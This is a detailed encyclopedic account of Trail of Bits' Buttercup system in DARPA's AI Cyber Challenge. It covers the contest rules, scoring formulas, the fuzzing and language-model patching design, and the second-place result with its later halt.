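# Buttercup, Trail of Bits' system in the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

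## The competition and Buttercup's first version, 2023 to August 2024

Buttercup is a program that finds security flaws in open-source software and writes the fixes without human involvement while it runs. Such programs are called cyber reasoning systems (CRSs). Trail of Bits, a company that audits software and builds security tools, made Buttercup for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Buttercup was one of seven finalists and took second place in August 2025. Trail of Bits then released the code.

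DARPA announced the contest on 9 August 2023. According to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), the agency held it because open-source software makes up most of the code that runs critical infrastructure in the United States, and volunteers develop much of that software. The agency set aside $29.5 million for prizes, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the competitors access to their models. The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and the final followed a year later with prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. In both rounds, the organisers put vulnerabilities into real C and Java projects, and the competing systems had to find and fix them without human help.

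### What the systems had to do

Suppose a photo program written in C sets aside 16 bytes of memory for a picture's caption. Each picture file contains its caption's length, and the program copies that many bytes into the space without checking that they fit. A file with a 40-byte caption makes the program write 24 bytes past the end of the space, overwriting the data stored there. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who chooses those 24 bytes carefully can sometimes take control of the program.

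Fuzzing looks for such faults by running the program on many generated inputs. The fuzzer starts from seeds, here perhaps a few ordinary pictures, and repeatedly alters them, adding the useful results to a stored set of inputs called the corpus. The caption code may sit deep inside the program, so a developer writes a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes directly to the function that reads captions. A 24-byte overrun may do no visible harm in a test run, so developers build the program with a sanitizer, extra code that reports memory errors as they happen. If the file with the 40-byte caption triggers the sanitizer every time, it is a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

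The patch is a change to the source code, in this case one line that rejects captions longer than 16 bytes. Removing the caption feature would stop the sanitizer's error report too, so a patch must also pass tests of the program's normal behavior. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) similarly bars teams from fixing a double free, where a program releases the same memory twice, by removing every call that releases memory.

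Static analysis examines source code without running it. A static analysis tool would probably flag the caption copy, because the length comes from the file and there is no check near the copy. The warning would be false if another function had already rejected long captions, and the tool doesn't provide an input that would show whether the warning is correct.

### From Cyberdyne to the draft rules

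Trail of Bits had previously entered DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2014 to 2016. It also called for fully autonomous systems, but those systems worked on compiled programs made for the contest, without source code or language models. According to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), the company's system, Cyberdyne, had 24 hours in June 2015 to deal with 131 insecure programs. It found vulnerabilities in 65 of them and rewrote 94. Cyberdyne came ninth, and only the top seven qualified. The company blamed its score on a single fatal flaw. Cyberdyne later found bugs for one of the finalists.

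Trail of Bits announced its AIxCC entry on 14 December 2023, the day after registration opened. DARPA had just published draft rules in its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023) and invited responses of up to 400 words. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format* (2024) sets out the company's objections.

Trail of Bits' main worry was that language models would have memorised known vulnerabilities. DARPA's sample challenge reintroduced a vulnerability disclosed in 2021 into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The company argued that detailed write-ups of such flaws were almost certainly in the training data of commercial language models, so a system could score by recall and then do badly on unfamiliar code. It asked DARPA to leave out every vulnerability disclosed before the models' training. It also complained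 that teams that knew the projects in advance could tune their fuzzers and models to them and end up with systems that were hard to use on other software. It wanted at least 65% of the challenges to come from projects that stayed secret until each stage.

The other two objections were about scoring. A submission had to name the sanitizer that its PoV would trigger. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software weakness types, has separate entries for out-of-bounds writes, out-of-bounds reads and general out-of-bounds buffer operations, and the caption overflow fits two of them. If DARPA built one sanitizer per entry and accepted only one answer, a submission could find a real bug and still fail for naming the wrong sanitizer, so Trail of Bits asked for coarser categories. It also pointed out that the score didn't measure the patched program's speed, so a patch could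 fix the vulnerability, make the program too slow to use, and still earn full marks.

DARPA's final rules addressed some of these points and not others. They required that under a third of the planted vulnerabilities derive from existing ones, a substantial concession on memorisation but not a ban. They named two projects in advance, the Linux kernel and Jenkins, a tool that automates building and testing software, and kept at least some others secret. The semifinal had five projects, so at most three (60%) could have been secret. DARPA kept the requirement to name the right sanitizer and never added a performance score. It credited public feedback in general for its revisions, and it is unclear how much Trail of Bits' comments influenced them.

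On 11 March 2024, DARPA awarded $1 million each to seven small businesses, including Trail of Bits, after government judges scored their written concepts for feasibility, technical soundness, open-source strategy and overall quality (DARPA, 2024). Four of the seven later reached the final.

Trail of Bits (2024) published the principles behind its design the same day. It took the idea of using many independent machines from Cyberdyne, so that a crash on one challenge would not stop work on the rest. It also concluded that AI should fill the gaps that conventional tools leave, based on VulChecker, a machine-learning tool that its staff had built with researchers at Georgia Tech. VulChecker beat a commercial static analysis tool on integer overflows, where a number grows too large for its storage, but had no advantage on simple stack buffer overflows, for which basic fixed rules already worked.

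The company was openly doubtful about large language models. In tests for the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, it had found that the models then available were novices at finding vulnerabilities in source code and writing exploits. It planned not to use them for tasks that needed much reasoning, since an early mistake would spoil every later step.

### Buttercup 1.0

Trail of Bits submitted the system on 15 July 2024 after three months' work. Trail of Bits (2024) gives the team's size as 19 engineers, which matches its list of names only if the count includes four people who helped in the early phases. The team worked remotely across time zones and had to redo finished parts several times because the rules changed.

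The semifinal rules determined much of Buttercup's design. To score for a discovery, a system had to submit the PoV, the name of the sanitizer, and the commit (a recorded change in a project's history) that introduced the bug. The organisers had replaced each project's real history with one large initial commit and a series of their own commits. Only bugs introduced in that series counted, with at most one per commit. A system could submit a patch only for a vulnerability it had discovered. The scoring server then reported whether the patch applied and the program compiled, but not whether the patch fixed the bug. A second attempt at the same bug lowered the system's accuracy score.

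The final score followed this formula:

Team score = DM × AM × [α · log₁₀(1 + D/α) + β · P]

D is the number of vulnerabilities found, P the number patched, and α and β are constants set by the organisers. Since D sits inside a logarithm, each further discovery adds less than the one before, while every patch adds the same amount. DARPA's draft included an example with a maximum of 50 points, in which a system that found everything and patched nothing got at most 16.6, less than one that found and patched a quarter of the vulnerabilities. AM, the accuracy multiplier, starts at 1 and falls as wrong or duplicate submissions pile up. DM, the diversity multiplier, rewards range:

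DM = 1 + log(1 + F) / (2 · log(1 + N)) + log(1 + R) / (2 · log(1 + N))

Here N is the number of CWE classes in the competition, F is the number in which the system found bugs, and R is the number in which it patched bugs. With seven classes, a system that found bugs in three and patched bugs in one would get a score multiplier of 1.5. The maximum multiplier is 2.

Buttercup 1.0 first used a language model to write seeds, or starting inputs, for the fuzzer, which shortened the search. In the photo example, random bytes would rarely form a picture file that the program accepts, but a model that has seen the format can write one with a caption straight away. Once the fuzzer had produced a PoV, Buttercup identified the commit responsible, as the rules required. This also gave the patching stage useful context. Several language-model agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in steps,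 then worked together to analyse the bug, propose a change, and revise it when validation failed.

This gave language models more of the work than the company's doubts in March might suggest, but the company was still cautious about their role. A model could propose an input or a fix, which Buttercup then checked with fuzzing and other conventional tests. The company described the models' output as probabilistic and relied on those tests to separate real vulnerabilities from false alarms.

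Each system had four hours per challenge project, three servers with 64 virtual processors each, no internet connection, and $100 for model queries. It could not use models that its team had trained or fine-tuned. According to *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024), by the rival finalist Theori, just feeding the Linux kernel's source code once through the cheapest available model would have cost about $130, so a system could not afford to have a model read all the code to look for bugs.

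Because of the limits, Buttercup had to get good seeds to the fuzzer early, rank the most promising leads first, and move computing power between tasks as the four hours passed. It also had to keep its model queries few and well targeted. Trail of Bits believed that looser limits would have let the system find deeper and more complicated bugs, which is plausible, but the semifinal could not test it.

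### The semifinal

The five projects were the Linux kernel, Jenkins, the web server nginx, the database SQLite and Apache Tika, a Java library that extracts text from documents. Buttercup did best on nginx, where it was the first system to patch a vulnerability. Trail of Bits (2024) reported that Buttercup was the first to patch six bugs and the first to discover three across the whole round. It was one of seven finalists, each of which received $2 million.

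Those figures come from a public leaderboard that listed only the first system to find or patch each vulnerability, so later discoveries of the same bug did not appear. Trail of Bits acknowledged that it knew neither the final scores nor how many teams had found the same bugs later. Under the rules, a system could patch only bugs it had found, so Buttercup must have found at least the six it patched first, and another system must have found at least three of those earlier. Buttercup's lead was in patching, which the company estimated was worth about three times as much as discovery.

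Theori claimed first place in the semifinal, with the most achievements and the widest range of bug classes. It had assigned two employees to the project.

A year later, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, AIxCC's programme manager, Andrew Carney, reported that the semifinal systems together had found 22 (37%) of the 59 synthetic vulnerabilities, which the organisers had planted. They patched 15 (25%), taking two hours on average per patch. If the organisers upheld all six of Buttercup's first patches, it was the first to patch six of those 15. DARPA set a modest bar for the final, requiring a finalist to have found more than one vulnerability in more than one class. Team Atlanta's system also found a real bug in SQLite that the organisers had not planted.

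Accounts differ on how many teams competed. Trail of Bits wrote of 42 before the semifinal and 39 after it. The first number probably counts the team submissions that the organisers accepted, which Woeste puts at 42 in *Hack to the Future*. The second probably counts the systems that DARPA (2024) reported receiving and testing, which it put at "nearly 40". If so, three of the accepted teams never delivered a system for testing, although neither Woeste nor DARPA says this. CyberScoop later reported 90 teams, which may include everyone who registered.

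The semifinal rules required a system to discover a bug before patching it, which disadvantaged systems that were better at fixing bugs than at finding them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) criticised this requirement, and the organisers dropped it for the final. The study's authors include staff of SIFT, the company behind the rival finalist Lacrosse. Buttercup may well have lost points because of the rule, but outsiders cannot tell without the full scores.

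In the slides of *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), Trail of Bits concluded that the semifinal had confirmed its general approach and that seeds aimed at particular CWE classes might have helped. Buttercup's clearest weakness was Java, where it needed better handling and more testing. Across all teams, only four of the 15 patched vulnerabilities were in Java. The semifinal's Java bugs differed from overflows. They included command injection, where an attacker slips an operating system command into ordinary input, and path traversal, where a crafted file name leads to a file that should be off limits. Random changes to a picture file will eventually overflow a caption, but they are much less likely to produce a working command, so a seed written for that class of bug gives the fuzzer a far better start. For the final, which had much larger budgets, Trail of Bits kept the overall plan but rebuilt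 the system almost from scratch.

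## How the rebuilt system finds and patches vulnerabilities, August 2024 to June 2025

Like the first version, Buttercup 2.0 finds vulnerabilities, gathers information about the surrounding code, and writes and checks patches, while a coordinating program divides time and money among those tasks. Trail of Bits said in its slides that it rewrote the system because it needed more complex analysis components, wanted to change the system's size and cost easily from round to round, and wanted the system to keep running when something went wrong.

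The final's rules explain much of this. According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup*, teams in the final's first practice rounds had at least eight hours per challenge, twice the semifinal's limit, and budgets of $10,000 per round for models and $20,000 for computing. Teams ran their own servers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They could also train their own models, but Trail of Bits used no custom models.

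The challenges changed too. In a delta scan, the system received a project and a set of changes that might contain vulnerabilities, while in a full scan it received only the project. Some challenges also came with SARIF reports, which are static analysis warnings in a standard format, and the system could judge whether each warning was valid. Buttercup no longer had to work out which commit in a long series had introduced a bug. The requirements for patches became stricter, because each patch now had to stop every PoV that any team had found for the vulnerability.

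Trail of Bits split the problem into small parts and gave each part to the technique that suited it. Michael Brown, Buttercup's lead designer, explained the split on the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). Brown considered language models poor at reading a program and producing an input that crashes it, or even one that reaches a chosen point in the code. Fuzzers do this well, but they are slow, and they look for bugs in general rather than vulnerabilities. Buttercup therefore uses fuzzers to find crashes and models to help the fuzzers. It has models write the patches because no conventional tool does that well.

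### Finding a crash

Suppose Buttercup receives the photo program with the caption overflow. The program must be in the format used by OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so it comes with build instructions and harnesses. According to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!*, Buttercup builds the program with and without sanitizers, then fuzzes it. If an input triggers a sanitizer, a crash or a timeout, Buttercup records it as a PoV.

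Buttercup uses the standard OSS-Fuzz fuzzers, libFuzzer for C and C++ and Jazzer for Java. It runs many copies at once, and Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* compares the scale to the 300 to 500 fuzzing agents of the rival system Lacrosse. Each copy picks a harness, fuzzes it in a short campaign and keeps the useful inputs in its own corpus. Other programs merge those inputs into a shared corpus, which later campaigns start from. If one copy finds a picture that gets past the photo program's format checks, another can lengthen that picture's caption. Zhang and colleagues counted up to 55 harnesses in a single project, and short campaigns keep any one harness from taking up all the machines.

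A language model adds inputs to the same corpus by writing Python programs that produce them, such as a program that produces a picture file. A program can calculate a checksum or compress a block of data exactly, while a model writing raw bytes would probably make mistakes.

The model has three separate tasks, and in each it looks up the relevant code before writing anything. In one, it determines what input a harness accepts and writes the first seeds, such as a small valid picture with a caption. In another, it writes inputs meant to reach a particular function. Zhang and colleagues call the targets "frontier" functions, presumably meaning those just beyond the code that the fuzzers have reached. For example, if no picture has yet made the program read a caption, the model examines the checks that come before that step and writes a picture that passes them.

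The remaining task is to find a vulnerability directly. The model might notice that nothing limits the caption's length, create a picture with a 40-byte caption, and see whether the sanitizer reports an error. If not, it revises its theory and tries again. The model gets guidance on particular CWE classes, because Trail of Bits had thought such guidance might have helped in the semifinal. An attempt that almost works still gives the fuzzer a good place to start. Trail of Bits called this the most expensive of the three tasks because the model has to explore the code thoroughly and test its theories.

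This direct search is somewhat at odds with Brown's view that models are bad at finding crashing inputs, and some rivals relied on it far more. By Trail of Bits' account, the finalist all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain got about 90% of its PoVs directly from models. Zhang and colleagues also tested fuzzing without models. They ran parallel fuzzers on the final's 63 planted vulnerabilities for up to six hours, with 16 processor cores per harness, and found 34. The finalists' systems found 22 that the fuzzers had missed, 14 of them in Java. Zhang and colleagues credit most of that gain to language models, although the competition's logs rarely show which technique found a given bug. Models probably contributed more to discovery than Brown's description suggests, but how much they helped Buttercup in particular is unknown.

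Finding some bugs depended more on choosing the right sanitizer. The organisers put an integer overflow into dav1d, a video decoder, and Buttercup was the only system that handled it. A signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so if the photo program multiplies a width of 50,000 by a height of 50,000, it will typically get a negative number instead of 2.5 billion. AddressSanitizer reports nothing at this point because it checks for faulty memory accesses, and none has happened yet. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer does report the overflow. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing could trigger the dav1d bug and attributed the other systems' failure to using the wrong sanitizer.

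### Collecting the relevant code

Some projects are too large for a model to read in full. Wireshark, a network analysis program used in the final, has 4.9 million lines of code. Buttercup therefore uses two conventional tools to make each project's code searchable, so that a model can find the parts it needs to explain a crash. Tree-sitter breaks source code into parts such as functions and types, and CodeQuery builds a searchable index of the code. For the caption crash, the patching model could look up the function that copies the caption and the definition of the 16-byte space. The models that write seeds use the same search.

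This search was a weak point in *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that write patches. Buttercup found no relevant code in 23.5% of the tasks and so produced no patch for them.

### Sorting the crashes

Many different PoVs can trigger the same bug. For example, captions of 17, 40 and 900 bytes all overflow the same space. In the final, Lacrosse generated over 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability before it ran out of resources and crashed.

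Buttercup first compares stack traces, the lists of function calls in progress when a program fails. It discards PoVs whose traces it has already seen and groups those with similar traces, which probably come from one bug. But one bug can produce quite different traces. The photo program might read captions both when it opens a picture and when it draws a thumbnail, and a crash in each case would leave a different trace. So once Buttercup has a patch, it groups the PoVs that the patch stops. If one length check stops both caption crashes, Buttercup treats them as the same vulnerability.

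Buttercup keeps sorting PoVs as new ones arrive. It tests them against its existing patches, merges groups that belong together, and updates its bundles, the submissions that state which PoV, patch and SARIF report concern the same vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues report that whenever a new PoV came in, Buttercup recalculated the smallest set of patches covering all its PoVs and immediately submitted any new patches in that set. Recalculating can give a better set, but it risks submitting a second patch for a bug that an earlier one already covers. The final's rules penalised redundant patches but not redundant PoVs.

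Testing PoVs against patches also had a competitive use. According to Trail of Bits, a patch had to survive every team's PoVs to score, so Buttercup could submit PoVs that might break other teams' patches.

Systems can also group crashes too coarsely. Zhang and colleagues describe five separate overflows in one function of shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy. The overflows differed only by line number, so systems that grouped too coarsely could not tell them apart.

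### Writing and checking the patch

Trail of Bits says the patcher has seven AI agents. Its slides describe them more loosely as software, security and quality engineers working together. Zhang and colleagues identify agents for root-cause analysis, strategy, patch creation, context retrieval and reflection on failures.

For the caption crash, root-cause analysis starts from the sanitizer's report and the code. It should find that the program takes the caption's length from the picture file without ever checking it. The strategy step then chooses a kind of fix, such as rejecting long captions instead of enlarging the space for them.

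The model writes the fix from pieces of code, each labelled with an identifier, a file path and line numbers. It returns the old and new versions of each piece it changes, and ordinary software makes the replacement. The model therefore doesn't have to write a patch file, where a wrong line number can make the whole patch unusable. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that in the final, Buttercup scored with a one-line patch and also submitted the competition's largest patch, at over 300 lines.

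Buttercup then builds the patched program, runs up to 15 PoVs per sanitizer against it, and runs the project's own tests. If a step fails, the reflection agent examines the failure and recommends the next step. A misspelled variable name might need only a new draft of the code, but if the 40-byte caption still crashes the program, the original diagnosis may be wrong.

The hand-offs between agents are otherwise mostly fixed. Conventional code determines what information passes from one agent to the next, and models decide how to proceed mainly when there is an error. Trail of Bits chose this arrangement to have more control over the process. The whole patcher took fewer than 6,000 lines of Python.

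Brown called the patcher the project's biggest success and had expected it to fix far fewer bugs. In the OpenSSF interview, Brown partly credited the small, focused tasks that the models received. The models had also probably seen the projects' code in training, which could make the bugs easier to fix. They wouldn't have that advantage on private code. This is a milder form of the problem Trail of Bits had raised in January 2024, when it objected to models recalling known vulnerabilities.

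*PatchBench* is less favourable to the design. It found that AIxCC systems did worse than general-purpose agents using the same model, and attributed most of Buttercup's failed tasks to the framework around the model. The benchmark appeared more than a year after the final, when models needed less guidance, so it is good evidence against building a patcher this way in 2026 but weaker evidence that Trail of Bits chose wrongly in 2024.

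Passing every test doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct. Zhang and colleagues ran two other patching agents on the vulnerabilities from the final and checked the results by hand. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. One patch for libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Some rival systems asked a model to judge finished patches or fuzzed the patched program again. Buttercup did neither, so it relied heavily on its collection of PoVs and on the quality of each project's tests.

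Buttercup never submitted a patch without a PoV. This policy reduced the risk of submitting fixes for bugs that didn't exist, but it left real bugs unpatched whenever Buttercup couldn't trigger them. Theori allowed up to two speculative patches for every patch backed by a PoV.

Buttercup treated SARIF reports just as cautiously. It compared the file, function and lines in each report with the stack traces of its PoVs, without using a model, and called the report valid only if one matched. When none matched, it gave no answer, because it might have failed to find the bug. It could therefore never identify a false report as false.

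### Model choice and spending

Buttercup used only non-reasoning models, according to Trail of Bits' web page for the project. A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Buttercup's workflow supplied many of those steps by asking for a diagnosis, then a plan, then code. Zhang and colleagues report that the team expected mid-tier models to be good enough for tasks this small.

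Trail of Bits named OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the patcher's preferred model, but of the roughly $21,100 it spent on models in the final, about $20,600 went to Anthropic and $600 to OpenAI.

The most likely explanation is that the patcher accounted for a small part of the bill, and that the search for vulnerabilities, the most expensive seed-writing task, ran on an Anthropic model. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens, the small pieces of text that providers charge for, in the competition's incomplete logs and found that one Anthropic model handled about 6.1 billion, over 90% of Buttercup's recorded total. However, the patcher used Anthropic's Claude models as well as OpenAI's, and the spending figures don't separate patching from discovery, so some of the money may have been spent on patches. Trail of Bits counted over 100,000 model requests in all, so the average request cost about 21 cents or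 less.

### Three practice rounds

The organisers held three unscored exhibition rounds before the final so that they and the teams could find faults in their systems. The first opened on 1 April 2025 with two delta-scan challenges. Buttercup found and patched a vulnerability in each, made no incorrect submissions, and spent about $1,000 of the $30,000 available. Trail of Bits described Buttercup as the best system in the round, although two challenges are too few to show much about its ability.

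The second round, scheduled for 6 May, had 18 challenges and included full scans and SARIF reports. Trail of Bits had rebuilt Buttercup partly to make it more reliable, but it crashed after processing three challenges because of a filename-length problem in the discovery component. The company later reproduced the round and reported that Buttercup succeeded on all 18 challenges.

In the third round, scheduled for 3 June, Buttercup found or patched vulnerabilities in 20 of 26 challenges. That total may include challenges where it found a bug but could not fix it. Trail of Bits had three weeks left before the planned start of the scored round on 24 June.

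## The scored final and the second-place result, summer 2025

The scored round ran for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) scheduled it to open on 26 June, two days later than first planned. Every team lost access to its own servers when the round began, so none could repair or restart a failed system. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on models, and submissions made after a system exceeded either budget earned no points.

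The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, with several running at once. A system had six hours for a delta scan and twelve for a full scan.

Accounts differ on the number of challenges. Carney counts 53 in 28 repositories, while Trail of Bits counts 48 in 23. According to Zhang and colleagues, 48 challenges were scored and five more were not, because they came without harnesses. The scored challenges used 24 repositories, and the unscored ones added only four more because the encryption library OpenSSL appears in both groups. Trail of Bits probably reached 23 by subtracting five from 28.

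The sources also disagree on the number of vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues count 63 synthetic ones, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Carney counts 70, of which the finalists together found 54. DARPA announced that the teams had identified 86%, which fits 54 of 63 but not 54 of 70.

### Scoring

A PoV was worth 2 points, a patch 6, and a correct judgement of a SARIF report 1. Each value fell steadily to half by the deadline, according to this multiplier:

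τ = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 · total time)

For PoVs and patches the total time was the length of the challenge. For SARIF judgements the clock started when the report arrived.

Suppose the photo program appears in a six-hour delta scan, and a system submits a PoV for the caption overflow after one hour. With five hours left, τ is 0.5 + 5/12, or about 0.917, so the PoV earns 1.83 points. A patch submitted after two hours earns 6 × 0.833 = 5.00 points.

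The system can then bundle the PoV with the patch for extra points:

Bundle score = 0.5 · (PoV value + patch value) + b

Here b is a bonus for including one of the organisers' SARIF reports. It is 1 if the bundle correctly pairs the report with a PoV, 2 if it pairs the report with a patch, and 3 if it has both. Without a report, b is 0, so the caption bundle earns 0.5 × (1.83 + 5.00) = 3.42 points, and the vulnerability earns 10.25 points in total. The maximum is 12, or 16 when there is a SARIF report to judge and include.

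A wrong bundle lost points. If the patch in this example had fixed a different bug, the system would have lost 3.42 points for the bundle instead of gaining them. But a system could correct or delete its bundles until the deadline without a lateness penalty.

The organisers added up these points for each challenge and multiplied the total by the accuracy multiplier:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

The variable r is the share of the system's submissions in that challenge that were accurate. Because of the fourth power, a small share of inaccurate submissions lowers the score very little. The photo example has three accurate submissions. One failed patch would lower r to 3/4 and the score by only 0.04 points, while nine would lower r to 1/4 and the score by 3.24 points, almost a third of the total.

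Inaccurate submissions included PoVs that didn't reproduce a crash, patches that didn't apply, didn't build or didn't fix anything, and redundant patches. A patch that built but failed the project's tests earned no points, though it didn't count as inaccurate. DARPA reasoned that human developers also revise their patches after seeing test results.

Duplicate PoVs didn't lower accuracy either, but they could still lose a team points, because the organisers scored only the last PoV submitted for each vulnerability. A system that submitted one PoV for the caption overflow in the first hour and another in the fifth would get the lower, fifth-hour value.

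### How Buttercup came second

DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025. Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19, finishing second with 219.35 points. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, won with 392.76 points. Theori came third with 210.68. The breakdown below uses Carney's figures.

| | Team Atlanta | Buttercup | Theori |
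|---|---|---|---|
| PoVs | 79.71 | 52.49 | 58.12 |
| Patches | 171.10 | 101.21 | 110.34 |
| SARIF judgements | 5.99 | 1.00 | 4.97 |
| Bundles | 136.38 | 65.29 | 53.57 |
| Total before penalties | 393.18 | 219.99 | 227.00 |
| Accuracy penalty | 0.42 | 0.64 | 16.32 |
| Final score | 392.76 | 219.35 | 210.68 |

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, beat Buttercup in every category. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that Atlantis found 43 vulnerabilities and patched 31. It ran many independent techniques side by side, including eight patching agents, and used 87% of its computing budget, while Buttercup used 22%.

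Theori's score was much closer to Buttercup's. Theori found 34 vulnerabilities and patched 20, slightly more than Buttercup in both cases. Without the accuracy penalty, it would have finished second, 7.01 points ahead of Buttercup. It instead finished 8.67 points behind, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

Theori lost those points because it submitted far more wrong answers. Only 20 of its 63 counted patches were correct, compared with 19 of Buttercup's 24. Most of Theori's errors came in bursts on a few challenges, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

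A team's penalty can't be calculated from its overall accuracy, because the multiplier applies to each challenge separately. In a post about the final, Team Atlanta put Theori's overall accuracy of 44.4% into the formula and got a multiplier of about 0.90. That would have given Theori about 205 points, more than five below its actual score.

Errors do little damage in a challenge where there are few points to lose. Suppose a system makes nine correct submissions in one challenge, worth 30 points. In another, it makes one correct submission, worth 2 points, and ten wrong ones. It keeps all 30 points from the first challenge and about 0.63 from the second, a loss of 1.37. Half of its submissions were correct overall, and a multiplier based on that figure would have taken away 2 points. Applying the multiplier to each challenge separately can also increase the penalty. Buttercup's overall accuracy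 would imply a penalty of 0.03 points, but it lost 0.64, so some of its errors must have fallen in challenges where it had more points to lose.

Theori would not necessarily have finished second by being more careful. Team Atlanta reports that Theori produced three correct patches without PoVs. If these earned Theori's average of about 5.5 points each, they were worth about as much as the whole penalty. A stricter policy would have avoided some errors but lost some or all of those patches. The final gap was smaller than the 12 points available for a single vulnerability, so one more good bundle could have reversed the order.

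Buttercup also outscored Theori on bundles, by 11.72 points. All 19 of its bundles were correct, against 17 of Theori's 19. Buttercup patched only bugs for which it had a PoV, so it could bundle each successful patch with a PoV. A patch without one could still earn its own 6 points, but not the points for the usual bundle.

Buttercup was also quick to find bugs. Its scoring PoVs earned an average of 1.87 out of 2 points, so it typically submitted them about an eighth of the way through a challenge. Theori submitted its scoring PoVs more than a quarter of the way through. Buttercup was slower than Theori to submit patches, taking about 22% of the available time compared with 16%.

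Java was still a weakness, as it had been in the semifinal. Buttercup earned 155.6 points in C and 63.8 in Java, while Theori earned 104.4 and 106.3. Buttercup's caution with SARIF reports had a smaller effect on its score. It judged only one of the 13 reports, and did so correctly, but even the best team in this category earned fewer than 10 points for its judgements.

### The company's claims

Buttercup made 75 submissions that counted towards accuracy, and 67 (89.33%) were correct. The eight wrong ones were three PoVs and five patches. Accuracy was 90.3% for PoVs but 79.2% for patches. Trail of Bits' slides rounded the overall figure to "~90%", which is fair, but its results post also listed "greater than 90%", which is slightly too high.

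Trail of Bits' product page for Buttercup attributes the 90% figure to the system reproducing every bug before reporting it. That explanation fits PoVs better than patches, because about one in five patches was wrong. Even the 79.2% accuracy figure for patches excludes any that built but failed the project's tests, because the rules didn't count them.

Carney's slides confirm that Buttercup scored on 20 different CWE classes. Trail of Bits described them as 20 of the 25 on the list of most dangerous weaknesses published by MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue. That description is wrong, because Zhang and colleagues list 34 classes in the final, and fewer than half of those are on MITRE's list. Buttercup covered 20 of the 34, which is still a wide range for 28 vulnerabilities, though some vulnerabilities count towards more than one class. For example, the organisers labelled one flaw in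 Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, as both path traversal and improper input validation.

Carney also confirms that Buttercup scored with a patch of over 300 lines, which Trail of Bits took as evidence that the system understood complex code and could make large changes safely. The patch had to stop the known PoVs and pass the project's tests, but its length doesn't show that it was a good fix. Many security bugs need only a line or two, and a maintainer has to review every line of a patch.

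Trail of Bits reported that Buttercup spent $39,600, or $181 per point, compared with $263 per point for Team Atlanta and $151 for Theori. Theori also won the organisers' award for the lowest cost per patched vulnerability, at about $1,590 to Buttercup's $2,080. Theori nearly matched Buttercup's score while spending a little over half as much on models, although Trail of Bits headed its discussion of spending "LLMs are money well-spent".

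Buttercup's 67 correct submissions cost about $590 each, much more than the average of about $152 per competition task in DARPA's announcement. The two figures probably measure different things. Carney put the finalists' total spending at $359,000, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. The finalists produced far fewer separate vulnerabilities, patches, bundles and SARIF reports than that, so DARPA almost certainly counted duplicate PoVs.

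Trail of Bits also said that Buttercup found at least one vulnerability that the organisers had not planted. Zhang and colleagues report that all seven finalists did so, finding 25 such vulnerabilities in total.

### The halt after phase 3

Buttercup appears to have stopped working after the third of the seven phases. Its score stayed flat from then on. The organisers' telemetry, the activity data that the systems sent during the round, contains nothing from Buttercup in the last four phases, though teams chose which telemetry to upload, so the missing data alone would not prove a failure.

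Zhang and colleagues think a full scan of Wireshark probably caused the halt. The project has 47 harnesses, each about 20.9 GB once built, and the total of about 1 TB can crash a system that doesn't manage its disk space carefully. Zhang and colleagues suspect the same cause for Theori's system, which stopped making progress one phase later.

This guess is plausible, but the evidence is better for Theori, whose telemetry showed activity on phase 1 challenges during phase 3. This suggests that Theori's system wasn't clearing up finished work. Zhang and colleagues mention nothing similar for Buttercup. Buttercup had spent less than half of its model allowance and less than a quarter of its computing allowance, so its budget was not the problem.

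Trail of Bits does not appear to have publicly explained the halt, although it promised further analysis once DARPA released more data. Neither its results post nor its conference slides mention the halt, though the slides do describe the crash in the second exhibition round. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025), dated 2 July, described the system as still competing. It may already have stopped by then, and the team had no access to the servers to check.

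The account of the halt therefore rests on Zhang and colleagues, who are not neutral. Their paper appeared at the academic conference USENIX Security in August 2026. Its authors include members of three rival teams (Team Atlanta, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse) and employees of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the competition for DARPA. A gift from Team Atlanta paid for part of the work. No one from Trail of Bits was an author, although Brown gave feedback and took part in discussions.

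The authors sent draft sections to all seven teams, and three confirmed them. Those may have been the three teams with members among the authors, who also checked the system descriptions. The paper's scores closely match Carney's, so there is little reason to doubt them. The explanation for the halt is less certain because it is a guess by people who did not build or run Buttercup.

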